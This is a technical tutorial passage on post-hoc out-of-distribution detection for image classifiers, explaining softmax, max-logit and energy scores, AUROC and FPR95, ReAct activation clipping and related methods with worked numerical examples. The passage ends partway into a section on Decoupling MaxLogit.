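# Activation Clipping, Logit Decomposition and Pruning for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs

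## How classifiers score unfamiliar inputs, and why they are overconfident

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, that an input differs in kind from the model's training data. The model is usually a classifier. A classifier trained to sort photographs into ten classes, including aeroplanes, birds and trucks, will also assign a photograph of an apple to one of those ten, because it can output only those classes. Researchers call inputs from the training distribution in-distribution (ID), and inputs that belong to none of the training classes out-of-distribution (OOD). A detector should accept ID inputs and flag OOD ones, so that a person or a more cautious system can take over.

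A change of style alone does not make an input OOD in this sense. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the standard benchmark for the field, counts a blurred photograph of a dog as ID because it still shows a dog. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) treats open-set recognition as nearly the same problem as OOD detection. It separates anomaly detection from both because the training data for anomaly detection may contain abnormal examples.

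Many detectors are post-hoc methods, which work on an already trained classifier without changing how it was trained. Some clip unusually large values inside the network, some split the winning class's score into components and weigh them separately, and some prune the network by setting part of its weights or internal values to zero. All of them try to correct the high confidence that ordinary classifiers often have on inputs they should not be classifying.

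### From activations to a score

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. The layer before the last produces a vector h, whose entries are the penultimate activations, or features. A ResNet-18, a common image network of eighteen layers, produces 512 of them. The final linear layer holds one weight vector wₖ and one bias bₖ for each class k, and computes a raw score for that class, the logit:

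zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

An OOD score condenses all this into a single number per input. By the usual convention a higher number means a more familiar input, and the detector flags whatever falls below a threshold. Three simple scores serve as the starting point for nearly everything that came later:

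| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | maxₖ pₖ |
| Max-logit | maxₖ zₖ |
| Energy | log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) |

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced MSP as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They warned against reading it as the probability that a prediction is correct, because their digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But a detector only needs unfamiliar inputs to rank below familiar ones, and the noise still tended to score lower than real digits.

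MSP is less reliable when there are many similar classes. Given a photograph of a dog, a classifier may split the probability between several breeds, so that no single probability is high even though the picture is familiar. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed using the largest logit as the score, because it does not shrink when another class also has a high logit.

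The energy score comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. (Their "energy" has the opposite sign, and they flip it before use.) It is a smoothed max-logit: it always lies between the largest logit and that logit plus log K, where K is the number of classes. The three scores obey a simple identity, which Liu and colleagues derive:

log MSP = max-logit − energy

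MSP thus depends only on how far the top logit is above the others, because the overall level of the logits cancels out. Liu and colleagues illustrate this lost information with two images given to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The MSP was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a photographed house number, while their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

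Liu and colleagues also argue that energy, unlike MSP, is aligned with the probability density of the inputs. That argument is weaker than the example. The standard training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, and adding the same number to every logit doesn't change them, so the loss does not fix the level of the energy score. Only experiments can show whether that level still carries information about familiarity, and it may do so for one network but not another. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe the trade-off between two other scores in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Max-logit uses only the largest logit, while softmax ignores the logits' absolute size. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, they find that the softmax score generally separates ID from OOD inputs better than max-logit does.

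### Measuring a detector

Two measures recur throughout the literature, and a small example shows how they work. Suppose twenty ID inputs score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five OOD inputs score 0.2, 0.5, 1.5, 4.5 and 10.5.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. The 20 ID inputs and 5 OOD inputs here form 100 pairs. The OOD inputs at 0.2 and 0.5 score below all 20 ID inputs, the one at 1.5 scores below 19, the one at 4.5 below 16, and the one at 10.5 below 10. So 85 pairs are correctly ordered, and the AUROC is 85%. Random guessing would give 50%, and a perfect detector would give 100%.

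FPR95 is the percentage of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Here, that means accepting nineteen of the twenty ID inputs, which puts the threshold at 2. Two of the five OOD inputs score above 2, so FPR95 is 40%. A lower FPR95 is better. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, whereas FPR95 describes one demanding setting, so a method can improve one much more than the other. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy on a CIFAR-10 network, the average FPR95 fell from 51.0% to 33.0%, but the average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%.

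Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags as OOD when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. The choice of positive class affects FPR95 but not AUROC, so comparing FPR95 across papers requires checking which class each paper treats as positive.

Results also depend on which OOD inputs the tester picks. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, separated near-OOD test sets, which differ from the training data only in meaning, from far-OOD sets, which also look clearly different. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues use the hundred other classes of CIFAR-100 as near-OOD, along with Tiny ImageNet, from which they removed 1,203 pictures that overlapped with CIFAR. Their far-OOD sets are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs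 in a thousand classes, they could not divide the test sets cleanly by meaning, so they sorted them by how difficult they were for existing detectors. Near-OOD scores on ImageNet are therefore low partly because the near-OOD sets were chosen for being difficult.

On this benchmark the three basic scores reached the following AUROC, in per cent. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet-1K with 200 classes.

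| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 83.3 | 90.1 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Max-logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 82.9 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 82.5 | 90.9 | 75.9 | 89.5 |

The two logit-based scores beat MSP by about four points on the far-OOD sets of ImageNet-1K. On near-OOD inputs, all three scores are within a point of each other, and MSP is ahead on two of the three collections.

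Results for text classifiers vary similarly. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on film reviews and found that MSP separated film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 95%. When they trained on fifteen newsgroup subjects and held out five others, the AUROC was 75%.

### Confidence far from the training data

Part of the overconfidence has a mathematical cause. Most of the image networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number pushes the softmax confidence in some class as close to 100% as one likes.

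A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A ray from the origin through x cannot re-enter a convex region it has left, and since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one and stay there. From that point on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes share the highest rate, the gap between the top logit and every other one grows without limit. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. The theorem needs only the mild condition that no two classes have identical linear parts in any region.

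*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) describes ODIN, a detector that divides all the logits by a constant "temperature" before the softmax. This cannot prevent overconfidence on distant inputs, because the gaps between the divided logits still grow without limit as inputs move away from the training data. The max-logit and energy scores are also unreliable far from the data. When the top logit grows with distance, both scores rise with it, so a very distant input can score as more familiar than anything in the training set.

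It is less clear how much this matters for real photographs. Hein and colleagues point out that pixel values are bounded, so an image cannot be scaled up forever. They tested the effect by multiplying random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and only 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images for each of the four datasets tested. Such inputs therefore exist within the range of valid images, but these ones were constructed artificially.

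The overconfidence is milder on ordinary OOD pictures, but still enough to spoil detection. The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an average top confidence of 95% on its own test images, 80% on house numbers and 76% on CIFAR-100. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, it accepted 78% of the house numbers. After Hein and colleagues retrained the network to give low confidence on noise, it accepted only 12% of the house numbers, but still about 71% of the CIFAR-100 pictures, which more closely resemble the training data.

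In diagnostic experiments, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, found that runaway extrapolation explained fewer failures than overlap, in which OOD inputs produce final-layer activations that lie among those of the training data. Softmax confidence still reaches AUROCs of 75% to 99% on common tests, which they attribute to filtering by the later layers. These layers respond to features that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar input tends to lack those features, so its activations are weaker or occur in odd combinations. Weaker activations shrink the gaps between logits, which lowers confidence.

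Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found the same weakening on eight datasets. As inputs drifted from the training data, the signal in the later layers shrank, the constant biases dominated, and predictions moved towards a cautious default, roughly the frequency of each class in training. Adversarial inputs, which an attacker designs to mislead the network, were an exception. Most of these tests used altered versions of familiar classes, such as sketches in place of photographs, so they are only indirect evidence about classes the network has never seen. Still, the result limits how far the theorem applies to modern networks. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) accepts it as a counterexample to the idea that outputs grow without bound, and notes that normalization layers, which rescale values inside most current networks, keep the activations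 bounded.

Even when activations are weaker overall, a few can be very strong. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), whose *ReAct* method clips large activations before the final layer, report such spikes in an ImageNet network shown photographs of unfamiliar plants. A single spike is enough to make a score misleading.

### A four-unit example

Suppose a final layer has four input units, two classes and no bias. Class A has the weights (1, 1, 0.5, −0.5) and class B has (0.5, −0.5, 1, 1). Two ID inputs, one from each class, each activate two units moderately. An OOD input activates the third unit strongly and the first weakly.

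| Input | Activations | Logit A | Logit B | Max-logit | Energy | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, class A | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4.02 | 98% |
| ID, class B | (0, 0, 2, 2) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4.02 | 98% |
| OOD | (1, 0, 5, 0) | 3.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.63 | 88% |

For the OOD input, class B gets 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 5.5. The max-logit and energy scores therefore both rank the OOD input above the two ID inputs, so each score would have an AUROC of 0% over these three inputs.

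MSP gets the order right because the strong third unit also raises the logit of class A, which keeps the gap between the logits to 2. But 88% would look confident on its own, and the correct order is fragile. If the third activation were 10 instead of 5, the logits would be 6 and 10.5, MSP would be 98.9%, and all three scores would get the order wrong.

### Where a method can intervene

Surveys usually divide post-hoc methods into two groups. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, distinguish methods that define a new score from methods that modify the model's internal values when it is used. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the two groups "scoring" and "enhancing" methods, and their list of formulas shows that enhancing methods act at different points. It helps to distinguish four places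 when following a number through the network.

A method can change the activations h before they reach the final layer by clipping, removing or rescaling some of them. It can also keep h and change the final-layer weights, for instance by setting the less useful ones to zero. Both approaches produce new logits, from which any of the three basic scores can be computed. Other methods keep the logits and compute a different score from them or from h. A method can also prune weights throughout the network, which changes h.

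The kind of overlap that Pearce and colleagues describe limits what the first three of these can do. If an OOD input and an ID input produce exactly the same h, no clipping rule, set of final-layer weights or score computed from h can tell them apart. Only a change to earlier layers could, and it might just as easily merge inputs that used to be distinct.

In the four-unit example, the OOD input's top logit is 5.5, and 5 of that comes from multiplying the third activation (5) by its weight for class B (1). Clipping would lower the activation, and pruning the final layer could remove the weight. A different score could leave both unchanged but give less weight to a logit that is large mainly because of one activation. Pruning the earlier layers might keep the third activation from reaching 5.

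## ReAct: clipping large activations before the final layer

ReAct, short for Rectified Activations, caps the penultimate activations at an upper limit, an operation better known as clipping. The name can be confusing because "rectified" in ReLU refers to setting negative values to zero.

Sun and colleagues found the large activations that inspired ReAct in a ResNet-50 image network. They computed each penultimate unit's average activation over ImageNet photographs, and then over photographs of unfamiliar plants from iNaturalist. The averages were nearly the same across units for ImageNet but varied widely for the plants, with a few units averaging far above the rest. Landscapes, textures and random noise produced the same pattern as the plants. Clipping the activations limits how much any single unit can contribute to a logit.

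### The algorithm

For a ceiling c, ReAct replaces each activation hᵢ by

h̄ᵢ = min(hᵢ, c)

and the final layer computes its logits from h̄ with its weights and biases unchanged. From these logits Sun and colleagues compute the energy score by default, because it has no settings of its own to tune.

Sun and colleagues collect the network's activations on ID images and set the ceiling c at a chosen percentile of them, so that at the 90th percentile nine activations in ten lie below it. They tried seven percentiles between 10 and 99 and kept the one with the lowest FPR95 on images of Gaussian noise, in which every pixel is an independent random number. The noise stands in for OOD data, so the procedure needs no real OOD images. The 90th percentile gave the lowest FPR95, which for this network meant c = 1.00. In addition to the spikes, a ceiling at the 90th percentile lowers about 200 of a ResNet-50's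 2,048 penultimate activations on an average ID photograph.

In the four-unit example, clipping at 2 leaves both ID inputs' activations unchanged and reduces the OOD input's third activation from 5 to 2.

| Input | Clipped activations | Logit A | Logit B | Max-logit | Energy | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, class A | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4.02 | 98% |
| ID, class B | (0, 0, 2, 2) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4.02 | 98% |
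| OOD | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.97 | 62% |

The OOD input's top logit falls from 5.5 to 2.5, while the ID inputs' top logits stay at 4. The OOD input now ranks last on all three scores.

A ceiling of 1 would be too low. It would cut the ID inputs' top logits to 2 and their energy to 2.13, while the OOD input, with both logits at 1.5, would have an energy of 2.19. The energy score would again rank the OOD input above the ID inputs, because clipping had removed much of what distinguished the ID inputs.

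### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR

Sun and colleagues tested the ImageNet network on four OOD collections: the iNaturalist plants, scenes from SUN and Places, and close-ups of textures. They chose the plants and scenes to avoid overlap with ImageNet's classes. All figures are percentages.

| OOD set | FPR95, energy | FPR95, ReAct | AUROC, energy | AUROC, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72 | 20.38 | 89.95 | 96.22 |
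| SUN | 59.26 | 24.20 | 85.89 | 94.20 |
| Places | 64.92 | 33.85 | 82.86 | 91.58 |
| Textures | 53.72 | 47.30 | 85.99 | 89.80 |
| Average | 58.41 | 31.43 | 86.17 | 92.95 |

ReAct lowered the average FPR95 by 27 points. In *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison on a ResNet-50 and found nearly the same drop, from 58.16% to 32.22%, so the gain is not specific to one group's set-up.

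The choice of test sets limits what we can conclude from these results. SUN and Places share many categories, such as badlands, cornfields and icebergs, so they are nearly the same test. Most ImageNet classes are animals or manufactured objects, which few people would mistake for a meadow or a woven surface. These experiments therefore don't show how well clipping works on near-OOD inputs.

Clipping also helped on a smaller network, MobileNet-v2, although Guglielmo and Masana find that methods which edit activations perform inconsistently across datasets and models.

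The gains from clipping vary with the score and the ID data. Sun and colleagues combined clipping with energy, MSP and ODIN, which divides the logits by a temperature. For the CIFAR datasets, they used a ResNet-18, again set the ceiling at the 90th percentile, and averaged the results over six OOD datasets. The table gives the average FPR95 before and after clipping.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
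|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 56.71 → 53.81 | 80.72 → 75.45 | 66.95 → 58.28 |
| ODIN | 31.10 → 28.81 | 66.21 → 59.91 | 56.48 → 44.10 |
| Energy | 35.60 → 32.91 | 71.93 → 59.61 | 58.41 → 31.43 |

On ImageNet, clipping improved energy by three times as many points as it improved MSP. This is probably because a spike that raises many logits together inflates the energy score more than MSP, which depends only on the gaps between logits. In the four-unit example, clipping lowers the OOD input's top logit by 3 but narrows the gap between its two logits by only 1.5.

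The CIFAR-10 gain is under three points and averages improvements and losses. On LSUN-Crop, a set of cropped scene photographs, clipping raised the FPR95 of the energy score from 10.2% to 17.0%, and from 34.8% to 40.0% when CIFAR-100 was the ID data. *VRA* (Xu, Lian and colleagues, 2023) tested clipping separately on a different CIFAR-10 network and found almost no change in average FPR95, which was 26.55% without clipping and 26.45% with it. FPR95 rose on five of the six OOD sets, but a large improvement on textures offset those increases. One likely reason is that the plain energy score already did very well on several of these sets. When few OOD inputs score too high, clipping has little to correct, but it still removes information from the ID inputs.

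### Choosing the ceiling

Sun and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test at each of the seven percentiles, and also measured how accurately the clipped network classified ID photographs.

| Percentile | Ceiling c | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | none | 58.41 | 86.17 | 75.08 |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57 | 90.45 | 75.12 |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39 | 92.39 | 74.76 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43 | 92.95 | 73.75 |
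| 85 | 0.84 | 34.08 | 92.05 | 72.91 |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51 | 89.54 | 71.93 |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62 | 74.14 | 67.14 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.70 | 57.55 | 1.22 |

Clipping only the top 1% of activations gives half of the total improvement in FPR95, which is consistent with the idea that a few very large activations cause much of the error. The method works well with ceilings from about the 80th percentile up, but detection quickly gets worse below that. At the 65th percentile, detection is much worse than with no clipping, and at the 10th, the classifier can barely tell the classes apart. The 90th percentile works best on the real OOD sets, and it is also the setting that was chosen using noise images.

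At that setting, clipping lowers ID accuracy by 1.33 points. The system can avoid this loss by computing the OOD score from the clipped activations and classifying accepted inputs from the original ones. Accepted inputs then get the same labels that the unmodified network would have given them. This requires a second pass through the final layer, which takes very little computation compared with the rest of the network.

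The effect of clipping depends on where it is applied as well as on the threshold. When Sun and colleagues clipped the output of the first, second or third of the ResNet-50's four blocks of layers, FPR95 rose from 58.4% without clipping to 84.8%, 76.3% and 63.9% respectively. Only clipping the output of the fourth block, which supplies the penultimate activations, lowered it. They suggest this is because early layers detect edges and simple patterns, which familiar and unfamiliar photographs have in common.

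Zhu and colleagues found that clipping early layers did less harm with BATS, a variant that gives each channel its own limits. Applying these limits to the third block alone lowered FPR95 slightly, from 58.2% to 53.8%. Applying them to all four blocks gave 26.1%, one percentage point lower than applying them to the last block alone. Some of the harm in the earlier experiment may therefore have come from using one ceiling for channels with different ranges.

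### Why clipping lowers OOD activations more

Sun and colleagues also give a mathematical account. They model an ID activation as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, with negative draws set to zero as ReLU would do. Clipping at c then lowers the average activation by

R = σ · φ(t) − (c − μ) · (1 − Φ(t)), where t = (c − μ)/σ

φ(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t, and Φ(t) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of t. The formula gives the average amount by which activations exceed the ceiling. Suppose μ = 0.5 and c = 1. If σ is 0.5, then t = 1 and R = 0.5 × 0.242 − 0.5 × 0.159, or about 0.04. If σ is 1, then t = 0.5 and R = 0.352 − 0.5 × 0.309, or about 0.20. Doubling the spread makes the reduction almost five times as large because far more of the curve lies above the ceiling.

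OOD activations differ from ID ones in a second way, since their distribution is skewed to the right. In the model, each unit has its own typical level on a given OOD dataset, and a few of those levels are very high. Averaged over units, the result is a curve with a long right tail. Sun and colleagues describe it with a bell curve whose halves have different widths, σ(1 + ε) on the left of the peak and σ(1 − ε) on the right, so that a negative ε stretches the right side. With ε = −0.4 the reductions grow further:

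| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No skew (ε = 0) | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Right skew (ε = −0.4) | 0.14 | 0.48 |

So if OOD activations are more spread out, more skewed or both, clipping lowers their average by more than it lowers the ID average.

Clipping lowers the OOD average more than the ID average in this model, but this does not determine which ends up higher. For ID activations with σ = 0.5, the average falls from 0.54 to 0.50. For unskewed OOD activations with σ = 1, it falls from 0.70 to 0.50, the same as the ID average. For skewed OOD activations with σ = 1, it falls from 1.18 to 0.70, which is still above the ID average. Clipping therefore removes some or all of the amount by which the OOD average exceeds the ID average. The model does not explain why most ID inputs score higher than OOD inputs in a real network, even before clipping. The natural explanation is that ID activations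 fit the weights of their class, but the model has no classes.

### From activations to logits

The scores are computed from the logits, so Sun and colleagues also have to work out how clipping affects the final layer's output. Suppose clipping lowers every unit's average activation by δ more on OOD inputs than on ID inputs. The extra drop in class k's average logit is then δ times the sum of that class's weights. If that sum is positive for every class, clipping lowers every average logit more for OOD inputs than for ID inputs.

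Positive weight sums are not guaranteed, and ordinary training tends to prevent them. The gradient of the standard loss with respect to the weights of class k is (pₖ − yₖ)h, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The pₖ and the yₖ each sum to one over the classes, so the gradients sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore doesn't change the average of the weights across classes, which usually starts near zero, and the usual penalty on large weights moves it closer to zero. If the weight sums average about zero over the classes, they cannot all be clearly positive.

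Sun and colleagues deal with this by adding a positive constant a to every weight, which changes neither the softmax probabilities nor the predicted class. They treat it as harmless for that reason, but it also adds a × S to every logit and therefore to the energy score, where S is the sum of the input's activations. Because S differs between inputs, this can change their energy ranking. In the four-unit example before clipping, S is 4 for the ID inputs and 6 for the OOD input. With a = 1, the ID energies rise from 4.02 to 8.02 and the OOD energy from 5.63 to 11.63, so the gap grows from 1.6 to 3.6. MSP stays at 98% for the ID inputs and 88% for the OOD input.

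The derivation thus applies to a detector that adds a multiple of the total activation to the energy score, and it leaves the original score, used in the main experiments, without a proof. Sun and colleagues point out that positive sums are sufficient but not necessary, and they report that clipping also helped after they added this term.

The assumption that δ is the same for all units also fits poorly with the motivating observation that only a few units spike. When a spiking unit has a negative weight for some class, clipping it raises that class's logit. The method usually still works because the scores depend mostly on the largest logit. A class tends to have the largest logit on an OOD input because its weights on the spiking units are positive, and clipping lowers those contributions.

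*Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) avoids the problem by dividing the range of activation values into intervals and choosing one output value for each to maximise the average difference in max-logit between ID and OOD samples. The resulting function closely resembles those that earlier researchers designed by hand. This is better evidence that reshaping activations can separate the logits, though the optimisation uses OOD samples that a deployed detector would not have.

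### Is a ceiling the best shape?

A ceiling is only one way to reshape an activation. Xu and colleagues looked for the function g that widens the gap between average ID and average OOD activations as far as possible, subject to a penalty for changing ID activations too much. The solution is

g(z) = z + λ(1 − p_out(z)/p_in(z))

where p_in(z) and p_out(z) are the densities of the activation value z on ID and OOD data, and λ sets how strong the change may be. A value three times as common on OOD data moves down by 2λ, and one half as common moves up by λ/2.

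On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues estimated the two densities and found that the best function lowers very high activations, as ReAct does, but also lowers very low ones and raises those in between. Their practical version, VRA, sets activations below one threshold to zero and clips those above another. Its average FPR95 on the four ImageNet test sets was 25.5%, compared with 31.4% for ReAct. Most of the improvement came from textures, where FPR95 fell from 47.3% to 21.5%, while VRA did slightly worse than clipping alone on SUN and Places. The best function depends on the OOD inputs, as the formula implies.

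Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied that dependence. They search for a function that reshapes activations so that the ID and OOD distributions differ as much as possible, with a penalty for keeping information irrelevant to the distinction. When the penalty has a large weight, the best function flattens out at high values, much like clipping. When the weight is small, the function turns downward, so extreme activations end up lower than moderately high ones. If the OOD activations have heavier tails than a normal distribution, the best function also removes small values. Their experiments link a large weight to noisier OOD data, which makes clipping seem like a cautious choice when the data is noisy. They suggest that ReAct implicitly assumes normally distributed OOD activations, whereas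 the theory of Sun and colleagues uses a skewed distribution. Both analyses treat units as independent, so neither describes a real network closely.

Zhu and colleagues explain the benefit of clipping by its effect on ID inputs. Extreme activations are rare during training, so the classifier may handle them badly, which adds random variation to the scores of ID inputs. The detector's threshold depends on these scores, so reducing the variation improves the threshold. Their method, BATS, limits each channel to within λ standard deviations of its mean. For a normal distribution, λ = 1 reduces the variance to 52% of its original value, while λ = 2 reduces it to 92%.

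Clipping also biases the average activation. After ReLU, it lowers the average by 0.083σ at λ = 1 and by 0.008σ at λ = 2. The formula for this bias is the one Sun and colleagues derive for the reduction R, with λ in place of t. In both accounts, clipping lowers the average ID activation by R. Sun and colleagues rely on OOD activations falling further, while Zhu and colleagues accept the reduction because clipping also lowers variance. The two explanations are compatible, and both predict that a ceiling can be too low. On the ImageNet test, BATS reached an FPR95 of 27.1%, five points below the figure Zhu and colleagues give for ReAct.

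A more basic objection is that extreme activations are themselves a sign of an OOD input, and clipping throws that sign away. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, keep the excess and use it as a penalty. They choose a threshold τ above nearly all ID activations, measure the length of the vector of overshoots, ‖max(h − τ, 0)‖, and count a multiple of it against the input. They tested this on intensive-care records from the eICU database, making artificial OOD inputs by multiplying a single variable by 10, 100 or 1,000. The AUROCs for one of their networks were:

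| Score | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 46.4 | 28.6 | 13.2 |
| ReAct | 61.6 | 71.8 | 76.1 |
| Energy with penalty | 69.2 | 87.1 | 93.6 |
| ReAct with penalty | 70.3 | 88.0 | 93.6 |

With the plain energy score, more distant inputs look more familiar, as Hein and colleagues' theorem suggests. Clipping stops the score from growing indefinitely. ReLU and the ceiling keep every activation between 0 and c, so no logit can exceed a fixed limit, however far away the input is. But that limit may be higher than the score of a typical ID input. In the four-unit example, clipping changes the activations (5, 0, 5, 5) to (2, 0, 2, 2), which gives class B a logit of 5, compared with 4 for the ID inputs. A ceiling works well against one spike but less well against several at once, whereas the penalty grows with each spike.

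The information lost to clipping seems to matter little for ordinary photographs. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet tested with other image collections, Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 90.4% for the energy score, with or without the penalty. ReAct scored 81.8%, and adding the penalty raised this only to 82.0%. Clipping therefore hurt detection on this network, but not because it discarded the extreme values that the penalty can detect.

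### Where the spikes come from

Sun and colleagues propose that the spikes arise from batch normalization, a standard component of image networks. During training, a batch-normalization layer records the mean m and standard deviation s of each unit over the ID data. In use, it transforms each value z into

γ · (z − m)/s + β

where γ and β are constants that the network learned. For ID inputs this keeps the units on a common scale. An OOD input goes through the same formula with the same m and s, although its own values may be distributed quite differently. Suppose a unit had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on the training data. An OOD photograph that pushes it to 2 produces a normalized value of 10, far beyond anything that the later layers met in training.

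To test this, Sun and colleagues replaced the stored statistics with ones they computed from a batch of OOD images. The spikes disappeared, and the units' averages became nearly constant, as on ID data. The average AUROC over the four ImageNet test sets rose to 97.1%, compared with 92.95% for ReAct and 86.17% for energy alone. It was 99.59% on iNaturalist and 91.43% on textures, where ReAct also gained least in FPR95.

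The other two figures are 99.09% and 98.32%. Sun and colleagues list the first under Places and the second under SUN, but they appear to have swapped the headings, since the energy and ReAct figures in each column match the main results for the other collection. Sun (2023) repeats this order in *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*. Correcting the headings gives 99.09% for SUN and 98.32% for Places, and doesn't change the averages.

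Sun and colleagues call this experiment an oracle because it requires a batch of inputs already known to be OOD, and they regard its result as an upper bound for ReAct. The experiment is weaker evidence about the cause than the figures suggest. Normalizing a batch by its own mean and standard deviation forces each normalized unit back to the mean and spread it had in training, so much of the even activation pattern results from the normalization itself. The experiment also processes ID and OOD images with what are in effect two different networks, and that difference alone may make them easy to separate.

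Networks without batch normalization are a better test of whether mismatched stored statistics cause the irregular activations. Group normalization computes its mean and variance from each input image, and weight normalization rescales the weights instead of normalizing activations, so neither stores activation statistics that could fail to match a new input. Sun and colleagues still found irregular OOD activations in ImageNet networks of both kinds, and clipping improved OOD detection in both.

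| Network | FPR95, energy | FPR95, ReAct | AUROC, energy | AUROC, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 58.41 | 31.43 | 86.17 | 92.95 |
| Group normalization | 66.28 | 51.58 | 85.38 | 87.48 |
| Weight normalization | 50.34 | 26.80 | 87.62 | 93.76 |

ReAct reduces FPR95 by 23.5 points with weight normalization, nearly as much as with batch normalization. Mismatched statistics may well enlarge the spikes in a network that stores them, but they cannot be the only cause. Sun and colleagues offer a broader explanation for all three kinds of normalization, which is that training adapts a network's activations to the ID data and nothing keeps them regular on other inputs.

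The gains with group normalization are smaller, and on textures AUROC fell from 83.2% to 81.8%. Removing batch normalization also does not reliably improve detection before any clipping. In these experiments the network with group normalization had the highest FPR95 of the three. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) reports the opposite ordering for its own training method, where group normalization combined with weight standardization beat batch normalization by 4.37 points in OOD detection. It attributes the difference to stronger neural collapse under batch normalization, not to stored statistics. Neural collapse is the tendency of training to squeeze all the activation vectors of a class towards a single point.

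## Decoupling MaxLogit: weighing cosine similarity and feature norm separately

Clipping changes the activations before the final layer turns them into logits. Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, change only the score, leaving the activations and weights as they are. They split the largest logit into one part that depends on the activation vector's direction and another that depends on its length, and weigh the two separately.

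### Splitting the largest logit

The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Leaving out the bias, the logit of class k is therefore

zₖ = ‖wₖ‖ · ‖h‖ · cos(wₖ, h)

The feature norm ‖h‖ is the same for every class. The weight norms ‖wₖ‖ can differ, but they become nearly equal late in training, as part of neural collapse. If they all have the value w, the largest logit is

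maxₖ zₖ = w · ‖h‖ · maxₖ cos(wₖ, h)

Zhang and Xiang call the cosine factor MaxCosine and the feature norm MaxNorm, although each input has only one norm. MaxCosine measures how well the pattern of activations matches the weights of the best-matching class, regardless of the activations' strength, which MaxNorm measures separately.

In the four-unit example, both weight vectors have length 1.58. The table adds a faint input, with the same pattern as the class A input but a quarter of its strength.

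| Input | Activations | MaxCosine | MaxNorm | Max-logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, class A | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 0.894 | 2.83 | 4 |
| ID, class B | (0, 0, 2, 2) | 0.894 | 2.83 | 4 |
| OOD | (1, 0, 5, 0) | 0.682 | 5.10 | 5.5 |
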